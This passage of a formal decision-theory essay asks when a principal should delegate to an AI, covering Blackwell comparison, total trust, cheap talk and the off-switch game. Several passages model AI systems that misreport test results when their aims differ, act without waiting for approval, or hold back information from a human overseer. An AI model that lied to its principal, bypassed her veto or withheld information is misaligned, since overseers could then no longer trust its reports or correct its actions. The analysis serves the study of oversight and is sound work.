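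The theorem has other limits. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post, calls its conclusion "clearly false" when stated without restriction. The proof assumes that observing doesn't affect whatever determines the payoffs, as it would if the test damaged the goods. It also assumes that the agent has exact probabilities. A principal who can say only that "good" has a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 has imprecise beliefs, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to such agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose.

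### When one source is better for every decision

Good's theorem compares some information with none, but a principal usually has sources of her own. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician David Blackwell (1951) calls one source of information, or experiment, more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, a decision maker can achieve with the first any expected losses she can achieve with the second. He compared this with *sufficiency*. The first experiment is sufficient for the second if someone who knows only the first result can imitate the second by adding random noise.

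Suppose the principal has a test that passes 70% of good batches and fails 70% of bad ones. The AI could imitate it by running its own 90% test and reversing one result in four at random. It would then pass 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of good batches and fail 70% of bad ones. The AI could therefore achieve anything she could achieve with her test, and it would do at least as well without reversing any results. With the original payoffs, her test is worth 0.18 per batch and the AI's is worth 0.46. If she must choose in advance between deciding by her own test and delegating, she should delegate whatever the payoffs are, even though the AI never sees her result. Once she has seen her result, she has private knowledge, which is a separate difficulty.

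Blackwell proved that a sufficient experiment is always more informative. He also proved the converse when there are only two possibilities, such as a good and a bad batch. Seymour Sherman and Charles Stein then extended the converse to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

Many pairs of experiments are not comparable in this way. For example, a strict test might pass half of the good batches and no bad ones, while a lenient test passes every good batch and half of the bad ones. With the original payoffs, the strict test is worth 0.3 and the lenient one 0.2. If a bad batch loses only 1 instead of 2, the strict test is still worth 0.3 but the lenient one is worth 0.4. So saying that an AI "knows more" than the principal may have no definite meaning until someone specifies the decision. A shared prior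 doesn't remove this problem. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) shows that the condition about random noise remains necessary even if the prior and the available actions are fixed and only the payoffs vary.

An AI that knows everything the principal knows and more avoids the problem, because its information partition is finer than hers and it could always ignore the extra information. But this reasoning assumes that the AI's evidence forms a partition, which means that the AI notices what it has failed to learn. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, gives an example of what can happen otherwise. Three states are equally likely, and a bet pays 3 in the first, 9 in the second and −6 in the third. Refusing the bet pays 0.

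| True state | States system A considers possible | A's choice | States system B considers possible | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | Refuse | 1, 2, 3 | Bet |
| 2 | 2 | Bet | 2, 3 | Bet |
| 3 | 3 | Refuse | 3 | Refuse |

In every state, A has ruled out at least as much as B. Yet A earns 3 on average and B earns 4. In state 1, A still considers state 3 possible, although it would have recognised state 3 if that were the true state. If A used this fact to rule out state 3, it would take the bet and also earn 4 on average. Both systems do better than someone with no information, who always bets and earns 2, so delegating to either is still worthwhile.

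### The reflection principle

These results require the principal to know a good deal about the AI's prior and evidence, but she will often know little about either. Philosophers who study deference instead ask how her probabilities should relate to the AI's, regardless of how the AI arrived at its own.

The best-known answer is the *reflection principle*. Let π be her probabilities and P the expert's, whatever those turn out to be. The principle requires that

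π(· | P = ρ) = ρ

for every set of probabilities ρ that the expert might have. In words, if she supposes that the expert has certain opinions, then under that supposition she should have them too. The batch example satisfies this, since she goes to 0.931 on learning that the AI is at 0.931. An AI with her prior and a finer partition always meets the condition. Reflection in turn guarantees that delegation is worthwhile, because whatever opinions the AI has, its choice is the one she would make if she learned them.

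However, *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains that reflection fails for *modest* experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the expert ones. Suppose ρ gives a probability of only 0.9 to the claim that the expert's opinions are ρ. Reflection requires the principal to give this claim 0.9 on the supposition that it is true, but the laws of probability require her to give it 1. So she can't satisfy reflection if she thinks the expert might be modest.

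One of their examples applies to the batch. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.9 for "good" when the batch is good and 0.2 when it is bad. The AI always arrives at the right figure, but it isn't sure it has read the evidence correctly. When it arrives at 0.9, it assigns a probability of 0.1 to the right figure being 0.2. The principal wouldn't adopt 0.9 herself, because learning that it was the right figure would make her certain that the batch was good. But she should gladly let this AI decide, because it ships every good batch and holds every bad one. That earns 0.6 on average, the most anyone could earn.

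Some philosophers have proposed a weaker principle for such cases, usually called New Reflection, under which the principal adopts the opinions that the expert would have if it learned what the expert opinions were. This permits deference to the modest AI, but also to one that is reliably wrong. If the numbers are swapped, the AI's probability for "good" is about 0.2 when the batch is good and 0.8 when it is bad. Both the AI and the principal would conclude that the batch was good if they learned that the expert probability was 0.2, so New Reflection is satisfied. But the AI decides without that information, so it ships all the bad batches and holds all the good ones, at an average loss of 0.8.

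### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues start from the decision instead. On their account, the principal defers to an expert if, in every decision problem, she would rather have the expert choose for her than choose for herself. The expert uses its own probabilities and her payoffs. They call this condition *Value*, and they look for a rule about opinions that is equivalent to it. The rule they find is *total trust*:

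E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

Here E(X) is the expert's estimate of X and E_π is the principal's expectation. If she learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, her own should be at least t, but it doesn't have to match the expert's. The modest AI passes, since her estimate becomes 1 when she learns that its estimate is at least 0.9. The reliably wrong AI fails, since her estimate becomes 0 when she learns that its estimate is at least 0.8.

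One theorem is that, in any model with finitely many states, the principal totally trusts an expert exactly when she would prefer to let it decide for her in every decision problem.

The argument from total trust to delegation is simplest with two options. Let D be the payoff from shipping minus the payoff from holding. The AI ships when its estimate of D is above zero. By total trust, the principal also expects D to be above zero across those cases, so she expects to do worse if she holds in all of them. Similarly, she can't expect to gain by shipping in the cases where the AI holds. The proof for more options is by contradiction. Suppose she expected some fixed option to do better than the AI's choices. Dorst and colleagues show that there would then be an option and a positive threshold such that the AI chooses that option whenever its estimate of the option's advantage over its own choice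 reaches the threshold. The true difference in those cases is zero, which is below the threshold, so total trust fails.

Conversely, suppose the principal does not totally trust the AI. For example, she might expect some quantity X to average only 0.8 when the AI's estimate of it is at least 0.9. She can then construct a problem in which delegating is a mistake. The AI must choose between X and a sure payment that is just under 0.9 but higher than any of the AI's possible estimates below 0.9. The AI takes X exactly when its estimate is at least 0.9, and she expects X to average only 0.8 in those cases, so she would do better to take the sure payment every time.

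It might seem enough to trust the expert's probability for every proposition, but Dorst and colleagues found a case in which this goes wrong:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected payoff of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the bet | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Principal's probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Expert's probabilities in state 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Expert's probabilities in state 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
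| Expert's probabilities in state 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The principal here trusts the expert about every proposition, even conditionally on any other. But the expert will take the bet in every state, and the principal expects it to lose. Total trust requires the principal's own probabilities to be a weighted average of the ones the expert might have, which gives a quick way to check any claim of total trust. This example doesn't meet that condition, but the batch example does, because 0.6 lies between 0.143 and 0.931.

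### Trust and accuracy

Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues count a measure as reasonable, roughly, if an agent always expects its own estimate to score better than any other particular figure. Greater accuracy on a single measure is not enough for total trust. Adapting one of their examples, suppose an AI gives half the batches a 0.9 probability of being good, and four in five of these are good. It gives the other half 0.4, and none of them are good. The principal would have given every batch 0.4. Her average squared error is 0.24 and the AI's is 0.165, so the AI is more accurate on this measure. But if shipping a good batch gains 0.15 and shipping a bad one loses 0.85, the AI ships the batches it gave 0.9 and loses 0.025 per batch on average across all batches.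 The principal would ship none and lose nothing. So a better average score on past cases does not establish that an AI should make a particular decision.

### Infinitely many states

Weatherson shows that with infinitely many states, neither total trust nor Value implies the other. In one of his examples, somebody tosses a coin until it lands tails. If the true number of tosses is n, the expert learns only that it is at most n. The quantity to estimate is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 0 if the coin never lands tails. The expert's estimate is 2/3 − 2⁻ⁿ/3, which gets arbitrarily close to 2/3 but reaches it only if the coin never lands tails, when the quantity is 0. So total trust fails at a threshold of 2/3. But the principal cannot use this to construct a problem where delegation goes wrong, because no sure payment is both below 2/3 and above all the expert's lower estimates.

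In his other example, the principal totally trusts the expert, but the expert's choices always pay nothing, although any fixed option has a positive expected payoff. This example needs infinitely many options and payoffs that grow without limit. Weatherson concedes that one might dismiss such models because of their odd payoffs, but he doesn't think the fact that humans are finite is itself a reason to prefer finite models. A smooth curve, he argues, is often a better idealisation of what someone has in mind than a very long list of cases. In the first example, total trust fails only in a case with probability zero. Neither example gives the firm much reason to worry about a decision with two options and fixed payoffs.

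### Trust about some questions only

Total trust covers every question, but the firm might want the AI to decide about shipping and not about whom to hire. Dorst and colleagues therefore also define trust relative to a question. The principal totally trusts the AI about whether batches are good if the condition holds for every quantity that depends only on whether they are good, both for estimates of at least t and for estimates of at most t. For a question with two answers, it's enough to check the probability of one of them. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that trust about a question is equivalent to wanting the expert to make every decision whose payoffs depend only on that question. They prove that wanting the expert to make all those decisions implies trust, but whether trust implies wanting this is open in general. The argument above about shipping and holding still works for two options,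 as long as the AI is never exactly indifferent between them.

*Local Trust*, a LessWrong post based on their paper, illustrates this with a weather forecaster called Alice.

| Alice's probability of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Without a forecast, you would put rain at 40%. If you learn that Alice says 75%, you go to 70%, so you don't satisfy reflection. But if you learn only that she says at least 75%, you go to exactly 75%, because the days when she says this include those when she is certain and right. You totally trust her about rain, although she may have no doubts about herself. So reflection and total trust differ even for experts who aren't modest, when the trust covers only some questions.

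Consider a bet that gains $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. On your own, you would refuse it. Alice takes it whenever she says 75% or 100%, which is worth $1.20 to you on average, because the gains from her bets at 100% outweigh the small losses from her bets at 75%. If you could hear her forecast and then decide, you would bet only when she was certain, which would be worth about $1.87. So you should prefer Alice's decision to your own unaided one, and your own decision after hearing her forecast to either.

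### Should the AI's opinion replace the principal's reasons?

The gap between $1.20 and $1.87 is relevant to a dispute about how much weight to give an AI's opinion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers systems that are clearly more reliable than their users in some field. According to a view he calls AI Preemptionism, the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons. The argument is that if the system has a better record than you, mixing your judgment into its answer will tend to make the answer worse.

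Lange rejects this view. He argues that even a very reliable system may not have considered something the user knows, and that its general success encourages users to assume it has. He also fears that people who rely on AI will find it hard to notice when it misleads them, because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. This description fits an image classifier better than a language model, which can express doubts, though not always the right ones. His third objection is that a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis loses her grounds for believing anything about the case and gains no new ones.

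He proposes that users treat the AI's output as one more reason, to combine with the reasons they already have. In practice, the user should withhold deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which the AI has been validated;
- there are signs of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

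Otherwise, the user should defer.

A defender of delegation can accept most of this. Local trust already excludes the first situation, and in the last the AI does not know everything the principal knows. If it does know all of it and shares her prior, she has nothing to add, because its 0.931 already includes her 0.6. If she averaged the two figures to give her own opinion some weight, she would count the same evidence twice and arrive at about 0.77. Suppose a bad batch lost 4 instead of 2. Shipping would then make sense only above 0.8, so she would hold every batch, whereas the AI would earn 0.38 per batch by shipping those that passed. Lange gives no formula for combining reasons and need not recommend averaging. If the principal combines them by Bayes' rule, she ends up at the AI's figure.

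When the principal does have something to add, as in Alice's case, Lange is right that she would do better to hear the AI's opinion and weigh it. But she would have to do this each time. The theorems about delegation compare the AI's decision with the one she would make without its help, which may be her only alternative when she has thousands of batches to ship.

Lange's worry about skill is harder to answer with these theorems, because they treat the principal's abilities as fixed. He argues that experts who always defer will lose the competence they need to catch the AI's errors, and that his account prevents this by requiring them to look out for exceptions. He offers no evidence that this is enough practice. If exceptions are rare, a user who follows his rule will defer almost as often as a preemptionist. To keep its people in practice, a firm could have them decide some batches without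 the AI. In the original example, it would lose 0.46 for each batch they held on the prior alone.

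## What a shared prior does not settle: values, honesty and private knowledge

The argument for delegation so far relies on the AI using the principal's payoffs and knowing everything she knows. The argument for agreement through conversation relies on both of them telling the truth. A common prior guarantees none of these conditions, so delegation or advice can still go wrong in the cases below, even though the principal and the AI agree on every prior probability.

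### Different payoffs

The AI discussed earlier, which we call reckless, loses only 0.1 by its own payoffs when a bad batch goes out. It ships whenever the probability of "good" exceeds 0.1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.091, so it ships every batch, even after a fail. The principal's average payoff is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. She would get 0 by holding every batch herself, and 0.46 from an AI with her payoffs.

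Many smaller differences in payoffs would do no harm here. An AI that counts a bad batch as a loss of L ships when the probability of "good" exceeds L / (1 + L). For any L between 1/6 and 13.5, it ships after a pass and holds after a fail, just as the principal would. So a lenient AI, which counts a bad batch as a loss of 1 instead of 2, is worth the full 0.46 to her. But with the test that is right only 55% of the time, the AI's probability of "good" is 0.647 after a pass and 0.551 after a fail. The lenient AI ships at anything above 0.5, so it would ship every batch and lose her 0.2 on average, while an AI with her payoffs would hold every batch.

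Herrmann and colleagues prove a general result of this kind about when a principal would want an AI with its own values to make every decision for her. They assume that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible options is rich enough. Under these assumptions, she would want this only if the AI shares every preference between options that she would have after learning exactly what it believes and values. The lenient AI fails this requirement, because at a probability of 0.6 it prefers to ship and she prefers to hold. She may never face a decision where this difference matters, but if she delegates everything, she has to allow for one. If she and the AI had the same payoffs, she would need only total trust in it to want to delegate everything.

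A principal can accept much more misalignment when she delegates only one kind of decision, even if she doesn't know the AI's values. Suppose she thinks the AI is reckless with probability r and otherwise has her payoffs. Delegation is then worth 0.46(1 − r) − 0.2r, which is better than holding every batch when r is below about 0.7. She can therefore delegate to an AI that is probably reckless, because the worst it can do is ship bad goods.

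This tolerance almost disappears if the AI has greater reach. Suppose authority to ship also lets the AI sign contracts, and a reckless AI would sign one that costs her 100. Delegating is then better for her only if r is below about 0.5%. Greater reach can also be a reason to delegate. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and both open a box whenever its expected payoff is not negative. Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to those three plus two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice gets 0.67 on average by acting herself and would get 1.90 by delegating to Bob.

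Two of their other examples weigh information against misalignment. In one, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, so Alice would open it and get 2 on average. Bob knows one of the two values that are not in the box, but opening it is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her, with equal probability. If he decided for her, she would get about 1.92 on average, slightly less than if she decided herself, so his information doesn't quite make up for his different aims.

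In the other example, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. Alice would leave it closed. Bob again knows one value it doesn't contain, but he is more risk-averse than she is. His decisions would earn her about $23 on average before she pays him, and even someone with exactly her aims could earn her only about $29 with the same information. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should let him decide even if he charges $50, but that fee is more than she would gain. The example still shows that a misaligned expert can be worth hiring at a lower fee.

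To compare such cases, Herrmann and colleagues add up the expected losses from wrong acceptances and wrong refusals over the gambles a principal might face. This works well when she and the AI would face the same gambles. When their gambles differ, Herrmann and colleagues also subtract the gains from this total. The resulting score penalises a missed gain twice, once as a loss and once as an absent gain, so a principal who wants the highest average payoff should compare average payoffs directly.

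### Advice from an AI with other aims

If the principal doesn't trust the AI to decide, she can ask what it found and make the decision herself. The reckless AI wants every batch shipped, so it would report 0.931 whatever the test showed. If she knows its payoffs, she will ignore the report and hold the batch. Her payoff is then 0, which is better than the −0.2 she would get by delegating. She and the AI share a prior, but they could talk indefinitely without agreeing because the AI's true posterior never becomes common knowledge. The lenient AI wants to ship only after a pass, so it has no reason to mislead her about the original test.

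When there are more than two possible actions, advice can be partly honest. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different aims. The sender can send any message without penalty, and the receiver can't check it. Economists call this *cheap talk*. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains its observation.

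Suppose the firm must decide how many crates to ship. The principal thinks the best number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. The AI knows the best number but would prefer to ship 100 more. Each has a loss proportional to the squared distance between the number shipped and the number they prefer. If the principal believed exact reports, the AI would add 100 to each, and if she subtracted 100 to correct for this, it would add more.

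A report of "low" or "high" can still be credible. Suppose "low" means that the best number is below 300, and "high" means that it is above 300. The principal then ships 150 crates after "low" and 650 after "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. When the best number is exactly 300, the AI would like to ship 400, which is 250 away from either quantity, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. It prefers to say "low" when the best number is below 300 and "high" when it is above. With a bias of 100 crates, no equilibrium divides the possible numbers into three or more intervals. With a bias of 10, there can be seven.

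In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared this sort of advice with delegation and found that a principal prefers to delegate unless the conflict of aims is too large relative to her uncertainty. The table gives the typical error in the crate example, measured as the square root of the average squared error.

| The AI's bias | Principal decides after hearing the AI's advice | AI decides |
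|---|---|---|
| 10 crates | 57 | 10 |
| 100 crates | 176 | 100 |
| 300 crates | 289 | 300 |

In the first row, the principal always gets 10 crates too many if the AI decides. If it only advises her, the quantity is right on average, but the advice is so coarse that the typical error is 57 crates. In the last row, the AI's advice is worthless, and she does slightly better by shipping 500 crates every time than by letting it choose.

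She could also delegate within limits. With a bias of 300, letting the AI choose any quantity up to 700 reduces the typical error to about 232, less than with either option in the table. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) explain in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that, in the standard theory, such restricted delegation is the right way to use local knowledge while limiting the damage from different aims.

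They tested this in a laboratory with human managers and workers. The worker knew which of four states had occurred. Both preferred the same project in three states, and their preferences were opposed in the fourth. As the fourth state became more likely, managers who delegated imposed tighter limits, as the theory predicts. But their choice between delegating and asking for advice showed no significant, consistent relationship with how well their interests were aligned. Workers mostly told the truth when interests agreed and distorted their messages when they didn't. The messages were more informative than the simplest equilibria predict, possibly because a few managers took them at face value, which gave even strategic workers a reason to keep them meaningful.

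Dessein's result doesn't apply to the choice between shipping and holding. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies a principal who must accept or reject a project on the advice of an agent biased towards accepting. If she has no evidence of her own, advice and delegation lead to the same decisions whenever the advice is informative. When the advice is uninformative, she is better off making the decision herself.

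Suppose the lenient AI runs two independent 90% tests on each batch. If the results conflict, the batch has a 0.6 probability of being good, so the AI wants to ship it although the principal would not. The AI recommends shipping unless both tests fail. She knows that some of these recommendations are bad for her, but 89% of the recommended batches are good, so she follows them all. She earns 0.442, the same as if she delegated. She would earn 0.478 if the AI reported both results honestly, and 0.46 if the lenient AI had only one test. Giving a misaligned AI more information can therefore hurt the principal, even when they share a prior.

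The argument so far assumes that the AI can say anything, true or false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Kartik, contrasts cheap talk with verifiable information, which agents can withhold but not falsify. If even the reckless AI had to attach the original test record to any claim of a pass, the principal could treat a missing record as a fail and earn 0.46. She must also know that the AI ran the test only once, because otherwise it could repeat the test until a batch passed and show her only that record.

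### When the principal has evidence too

In the earlier case, the principal and the AI each have an independent 90% test. If they pool the results, they ship only when both tests pass, which is worth 0.486 × 1 − 0.004 × 2 = 0.478 per batch. If the AI has her payoffs but decides using only its own test, it earns 0.46 per batch. The difference comes from the 9% of batches that pass its test but fail hers, which lose 0.2 each on average when shipped.

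The difference of 0.018 is small because the two tests give largely the same information. In the glove case, an AI deciding alone would hold every batch and earn nothing, whereas pooling their evidence would earn 0.5. The loss from leaving out the principal's knowledge therefore depends on how her evidence combines with the AI's, and a shared prior doesn't make it small.

Pooling evidence is easy if the principal and the AI want the same thing, because either can report a result and let the other decide. But even the lenient AI's reports become unreliable once the principal has her own test. If the AI's test fails and it admits this, she holds the batch. If it claims a pass instead, she ships when her own test passes, and the batch then has a 0.6 probability of being good. The lenient AI wants to ship at 0.6, so it claims a pass. It was honest when she had no evidence of her own, because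 a false claim would then have shipped a batch with only a 0.143 probability of being good.

Requiring both of them to approve each shipment doesn't help. The lenient AI would approve every batch, because it can rely on her to stop those that fail her test. She would earn 0.46, the same as with her test alone. Garfagnini and colleagues likewise found that unanimous voting makes the biased agent less careful. In their model, which has finely graded evidence, the principal does better by asking for advice than by voting or by handing over the decision after she has seen her own evidence.

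### A public prediction and a private expert

An organisation that uses an algorithm may wonder when to let a person overrule it. The child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to score reports of maltreatment. It automatically screens in cases for investigation if their scores exceed certain thresholds, and a social worker decides the rest. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models such arrangements. The principal and the human agent share a prior but may have different payoffs. Both see the algorithm's prediction, but only the agent sees a further signal.

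Xu's main condition applies when there are two possible actions and the agent's private signal has two possible results. After a given prediction, delegating is strictly better than deciding directly if and only if the two results would lead the agent to different actions and the principal would choose the same action as the agent after each result. This explains why the reckless AI is useless to the principal. She changes her decision at a probability of 2/3, while the AI changes its decision at 0.091. For delegation to be worthwhile, one of the AI's posteriors would have to be above both thresholds and the other below both, but its posterior after a fail is 0.143, which lies between them.

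Now suppose everyone sees the result of the firm's 90% test, and an inspector also has a second, private test. He is lenient in the same way as the lenient AI.

| Firm's test | Inspector's test | P(good) | Firm would choose | Inspector would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 0.992 | Ship | Ship |
| Pass | Fail | 0.600 | Hold | Ship |
| Fail | Pass | 0.600 | Hold | Ship |
| Fail | Fail | 0.018 | Hold | Hold |

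When a batch passes the firm's test, the inspector ships it regardless of what he finds, so the firm gains nothing by asking him. When a batch fails, he sometimes ships it when the firm should hold it. The firm earns 0.46 if it follows its own test and 0.442 if the inspector decides every batch. If he had never seen the firm's result, his decisions would have earned the firm 0.46.

Xu concludes that requiring a human to make every decision can make decisions worse, as can requiring the algorithm to be as informative as possible. Xu applies the first point to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. This is a strong reading of the article, since people can oversee a system without making every decision themselves.

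The firm can do better by making its test slightly less informative. Suppose it reports a random 6% or so of its fails as passes, and the inspector knows this. A reported pass then means the batch has a 0.9 probability of being good, instead of 0.931. If the inspector's own test fails, that probability falls to exactly 0.5, and he doesn't mind holding the batch, as the firm would prefer. The firm lets him decide after a reported pass and holds everything else. It now earns about 0.477, close to the 0.478 it would earn from honest pooling. Xu shows that the best algorithm often has this form, with full information in one direction and less in the other. To use it, the firm must know the inspector's payoffs and the quality of his evidence. Xu also notes that people who detected such a strategic algorithm might stop trusting it.

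### An AI that does not wait for approval

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies an arrangement between advice and full delegation, in which the AI may act but the principal can stop it. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. If the human is rational and knows everything the robot knows, a robot that serves her aims loses nothing by waiting.

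*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the common prior and common payoffs but lets the human and the AI see different things. In the main example, an AI is to delete files on a human's computer. The human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows which of the two versions the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives both a payoff of 0.

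| Payoff from running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human can base her decision only on her version. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. She then knows that the code is new whenever the AI asks for approval, and she approves only on version 2.0. This raises the average to 7/4, the most that any pair of strategies can achieve. So an AI that shares her prior and payoffs exactly should sometimes act without giving her the chance to stop it.

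When the AI and the principal each have a test result for a batch, the stakes determine which decisions the AI should refer to her. Under the original payoffs, it should hold the batch after a fail and ask for approval after a pass. She approves if her own test passed, and they earn the full 0.478 without exchanging any numbers. If they each lost 1 instead of 2 on a bad batch, a batch with conflicting results would be worth shipping. The AI should then ship after a pass without asking and consult her only after a fail. This earns 0.518, compared with 0.50 if it always waited.

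Garber and colleagues prove that one party can make every decision alone if the other's observations add nothing to its own, or if the other can report its observations in full. Between these extremes, better information never lowers the payoff from the best joint strategy, but it can make the AI wait for approval less often. In a variant of the file example, the AI always waits if the human sees only the first digit of her version number. If she sees the whole number, the AI should run one type of code without asking. She can then infer the type of code from a request for approval, and she knows enough to refuse in the one case that would do serious damage. Letting the AI send her one more kind of message can also make it wait less often.

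These results assume that asking for approval loses nothing, that the interaction happens only once, and that the principal and the AI have the same payoffs. The principal cannot easily check the last assumption from the AI's behaviour. For example, when a bad batch loses 1, an AI with her payoffs and the reckless AI both ship after a pass without asking. She faces a similar difficulty in deciding whether to keep a veto. Dessein found that keeping one usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme, and she may not know whether it is.

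Garber and colleagues also consider a human who bases her decision on her own evidence and infers nothing from the AI's choice to ask her. Giving her better information can make the outcome worse by her own payoffs. An AI that shares her prior and her aims could then have a reason to withhold information from her.

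## Delegating to an AI whose prior differs

An AI can have the principal's payoffs and run a good test, and still make decisions that are bad by her prior because it started from a different one. Suppose its prior for "good" is 0.98. Its probability is 0.998 after a pass and 0.845 after a fail. Both are above the shipping threshold of 2/3, so it ships every batch regardless of the test result, which is worth −0.2 per batch by her prior of 0.6. An AI with a prior of 0.1 only gets to 0.5 after a pass, so it holds every batch regardless of the result, and delegating to it is worth 0.

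Smaller differences in priors do no harm here. With any prior between about 0.18 and 0.95, the AI ships after a pass and holds after a fail, and the principal gets the full 0.46. For example, an AI with a prior of 0.3 would have a posterior of 0.794 after a pass, while hers would be 0.931. Their probabilities would differ for every batch, but the AI would make the same decisions she would.

She could not safely delegate every possible decision to it, though, because even a small known difference in priors rules out total trust. After a pass, an AI with a prior of 0.61 would assign a probability of 0.934, and she would assign 0.931. If a decision depended on whether the probability exceeded 0.932, the AI would therefore choose wrongly by her prior, although the mistake would do her very little harm.

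### Hearing the AI's opinion instead

If the principal knows the AI's prior, she can undo its effect. This is easiest to see with odds, the probability that a batch is good divided by the probability that it is bad. When two agents agree about how reliable the test is, its result multiplies their odds by the same factor, so

her posterior odds = AI's posterior odds × (her prior odds / AI's prior odds).

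The AI that starts at 0.98 has prior odds of 49, and a pass raises them to 441. Her prior odds are 1.5, so her odds after the pass are 441 × 1.5 / 49 = 13.5, a probability of 0.931. The AI that starts at 0.1 reports 0.5 after a pass, and the same calculation gives 0.931. As an adviser, each AI is worth 0.46 to her, as much as an AI with her own prior.

This assumes that the AI reports honestly. After a fail, the AI that started at 0.98 still thinks the batch should go out. If it could report a false pass, it would expect doing so to benefit her by her own payoffs. It therefore has an incentive to lie, as the reckless AI does, and she needs the same protection, such as seeing the test record.

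She also has to know the AI's prior. Suppose she thinks the AI is equally likely to have started at 0.1 or at 0.9, and it reports 0.5. An AI that started at 0.1 reports this after a pass, and one that started at 0.9 reports it after a fail. The report therefore gives her no evidence about the test result, and she stays at 0.6. She ships only if the AI reports 0.988, which means it started at 0.9 and saw a pass. Advice then loses its advantage over delegating, since she expects 0.23 from either.

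She can recover that advantage by asking for the test result itself, or for the AI's estimate before the test. If the AI uses the same prior for every batch, she can also infer that prior from the first report other than 0.5.

### When evidence brings opinions together

More evidence about a batch can make the difference in priors unimportant. After a second independent fail, the AI that started at 0.98 drops to 0.377 and holds the batch. After a second pass, the AI that started at 0.1 rises to 0.9 and ships it. The ratio between either AI's odds and the principal's stays the same, but it matters less as the evidence pushes all their probabilities towards 0 or 1.

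David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* contrasts it with Aumann's theorem, in which agents share a prior but have different information. Here the agents have different priors and see the same data. The theorem concerns the largest difference between the probabilities that the two agents assign to any future event. If the second agent gives zero probability only to events that the first also gives zero, then the first is certain that this difference will shrink to zero as the data accumulate. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the two-sided version of this condition as agreement about which events are possible.

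QuantEcon simulates two agents who watch the same coin. One starts by giving heads a probability of 0.11 and the other 0.89, but neither rules out any possible bias. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01. The distance d is still 0.23, because it also covers events that depend on thousands of future tosses. A principal and an AI could therefore agree closely about the next batch well before they agree about a contract that depends on the next ten thousand.

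The priors in the batch example can be too rigid for this to happen. Suppose the principal is certain that 60% of all batches are good in the long run, and the AI is certain that 98% are. Each gives the other's figure zero probability and would attribute any record of past batches, however long, to luck, so d stays at 1 forever.

The condition can also hold in only one direction. Suppose the AI is still certain of 98%, while the principal gives that figure a probability of 0.1 and 60% a probability of 0.9. The AI is certain that the record will convince her of 98%, but she thinks it 90% likely that the record will convince her of 60% and leave the AI's view unchanged.

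Even when the condition holds both ways, the theorem describes only what the agents expect. Each agent in the simulation gives zero probability to the coin's bias being exactly 0.65, since this is one point among infinitely many, so the theorem doesn't cover the coin they watch. QuantEcon instead uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to explain why their opinions still merge.

### When the evidence itself is in doubt

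Two agents can come to agree about all future test results and still disagree about the goods. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies agents who see the same endless series of signals but are slightly unsure how to interpret them. If the agents knew how reliable the signals were, they could learn the truth from the long-run frequencies. The paper shows that an arbitrarily small doubt about that reliability can keep their opinions from converging.

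Their basic example can be adapted to a single batch that the firm tests repeatedly. The principal is 99% sure that each test is right between 89.5% and 90.5% of the time. The AI is 99% sure that the figure is between 91.5% and 92.5%. Each leaves a 1% chance that the reliability is anywhere from 0 to 100%, separately for good and bad batches.

| Long-run share of passes | Principal, who starts at 0.6 | AI, which starts at 0.1 |
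|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.1 |
| 92% | 0.6 | 0.999 |

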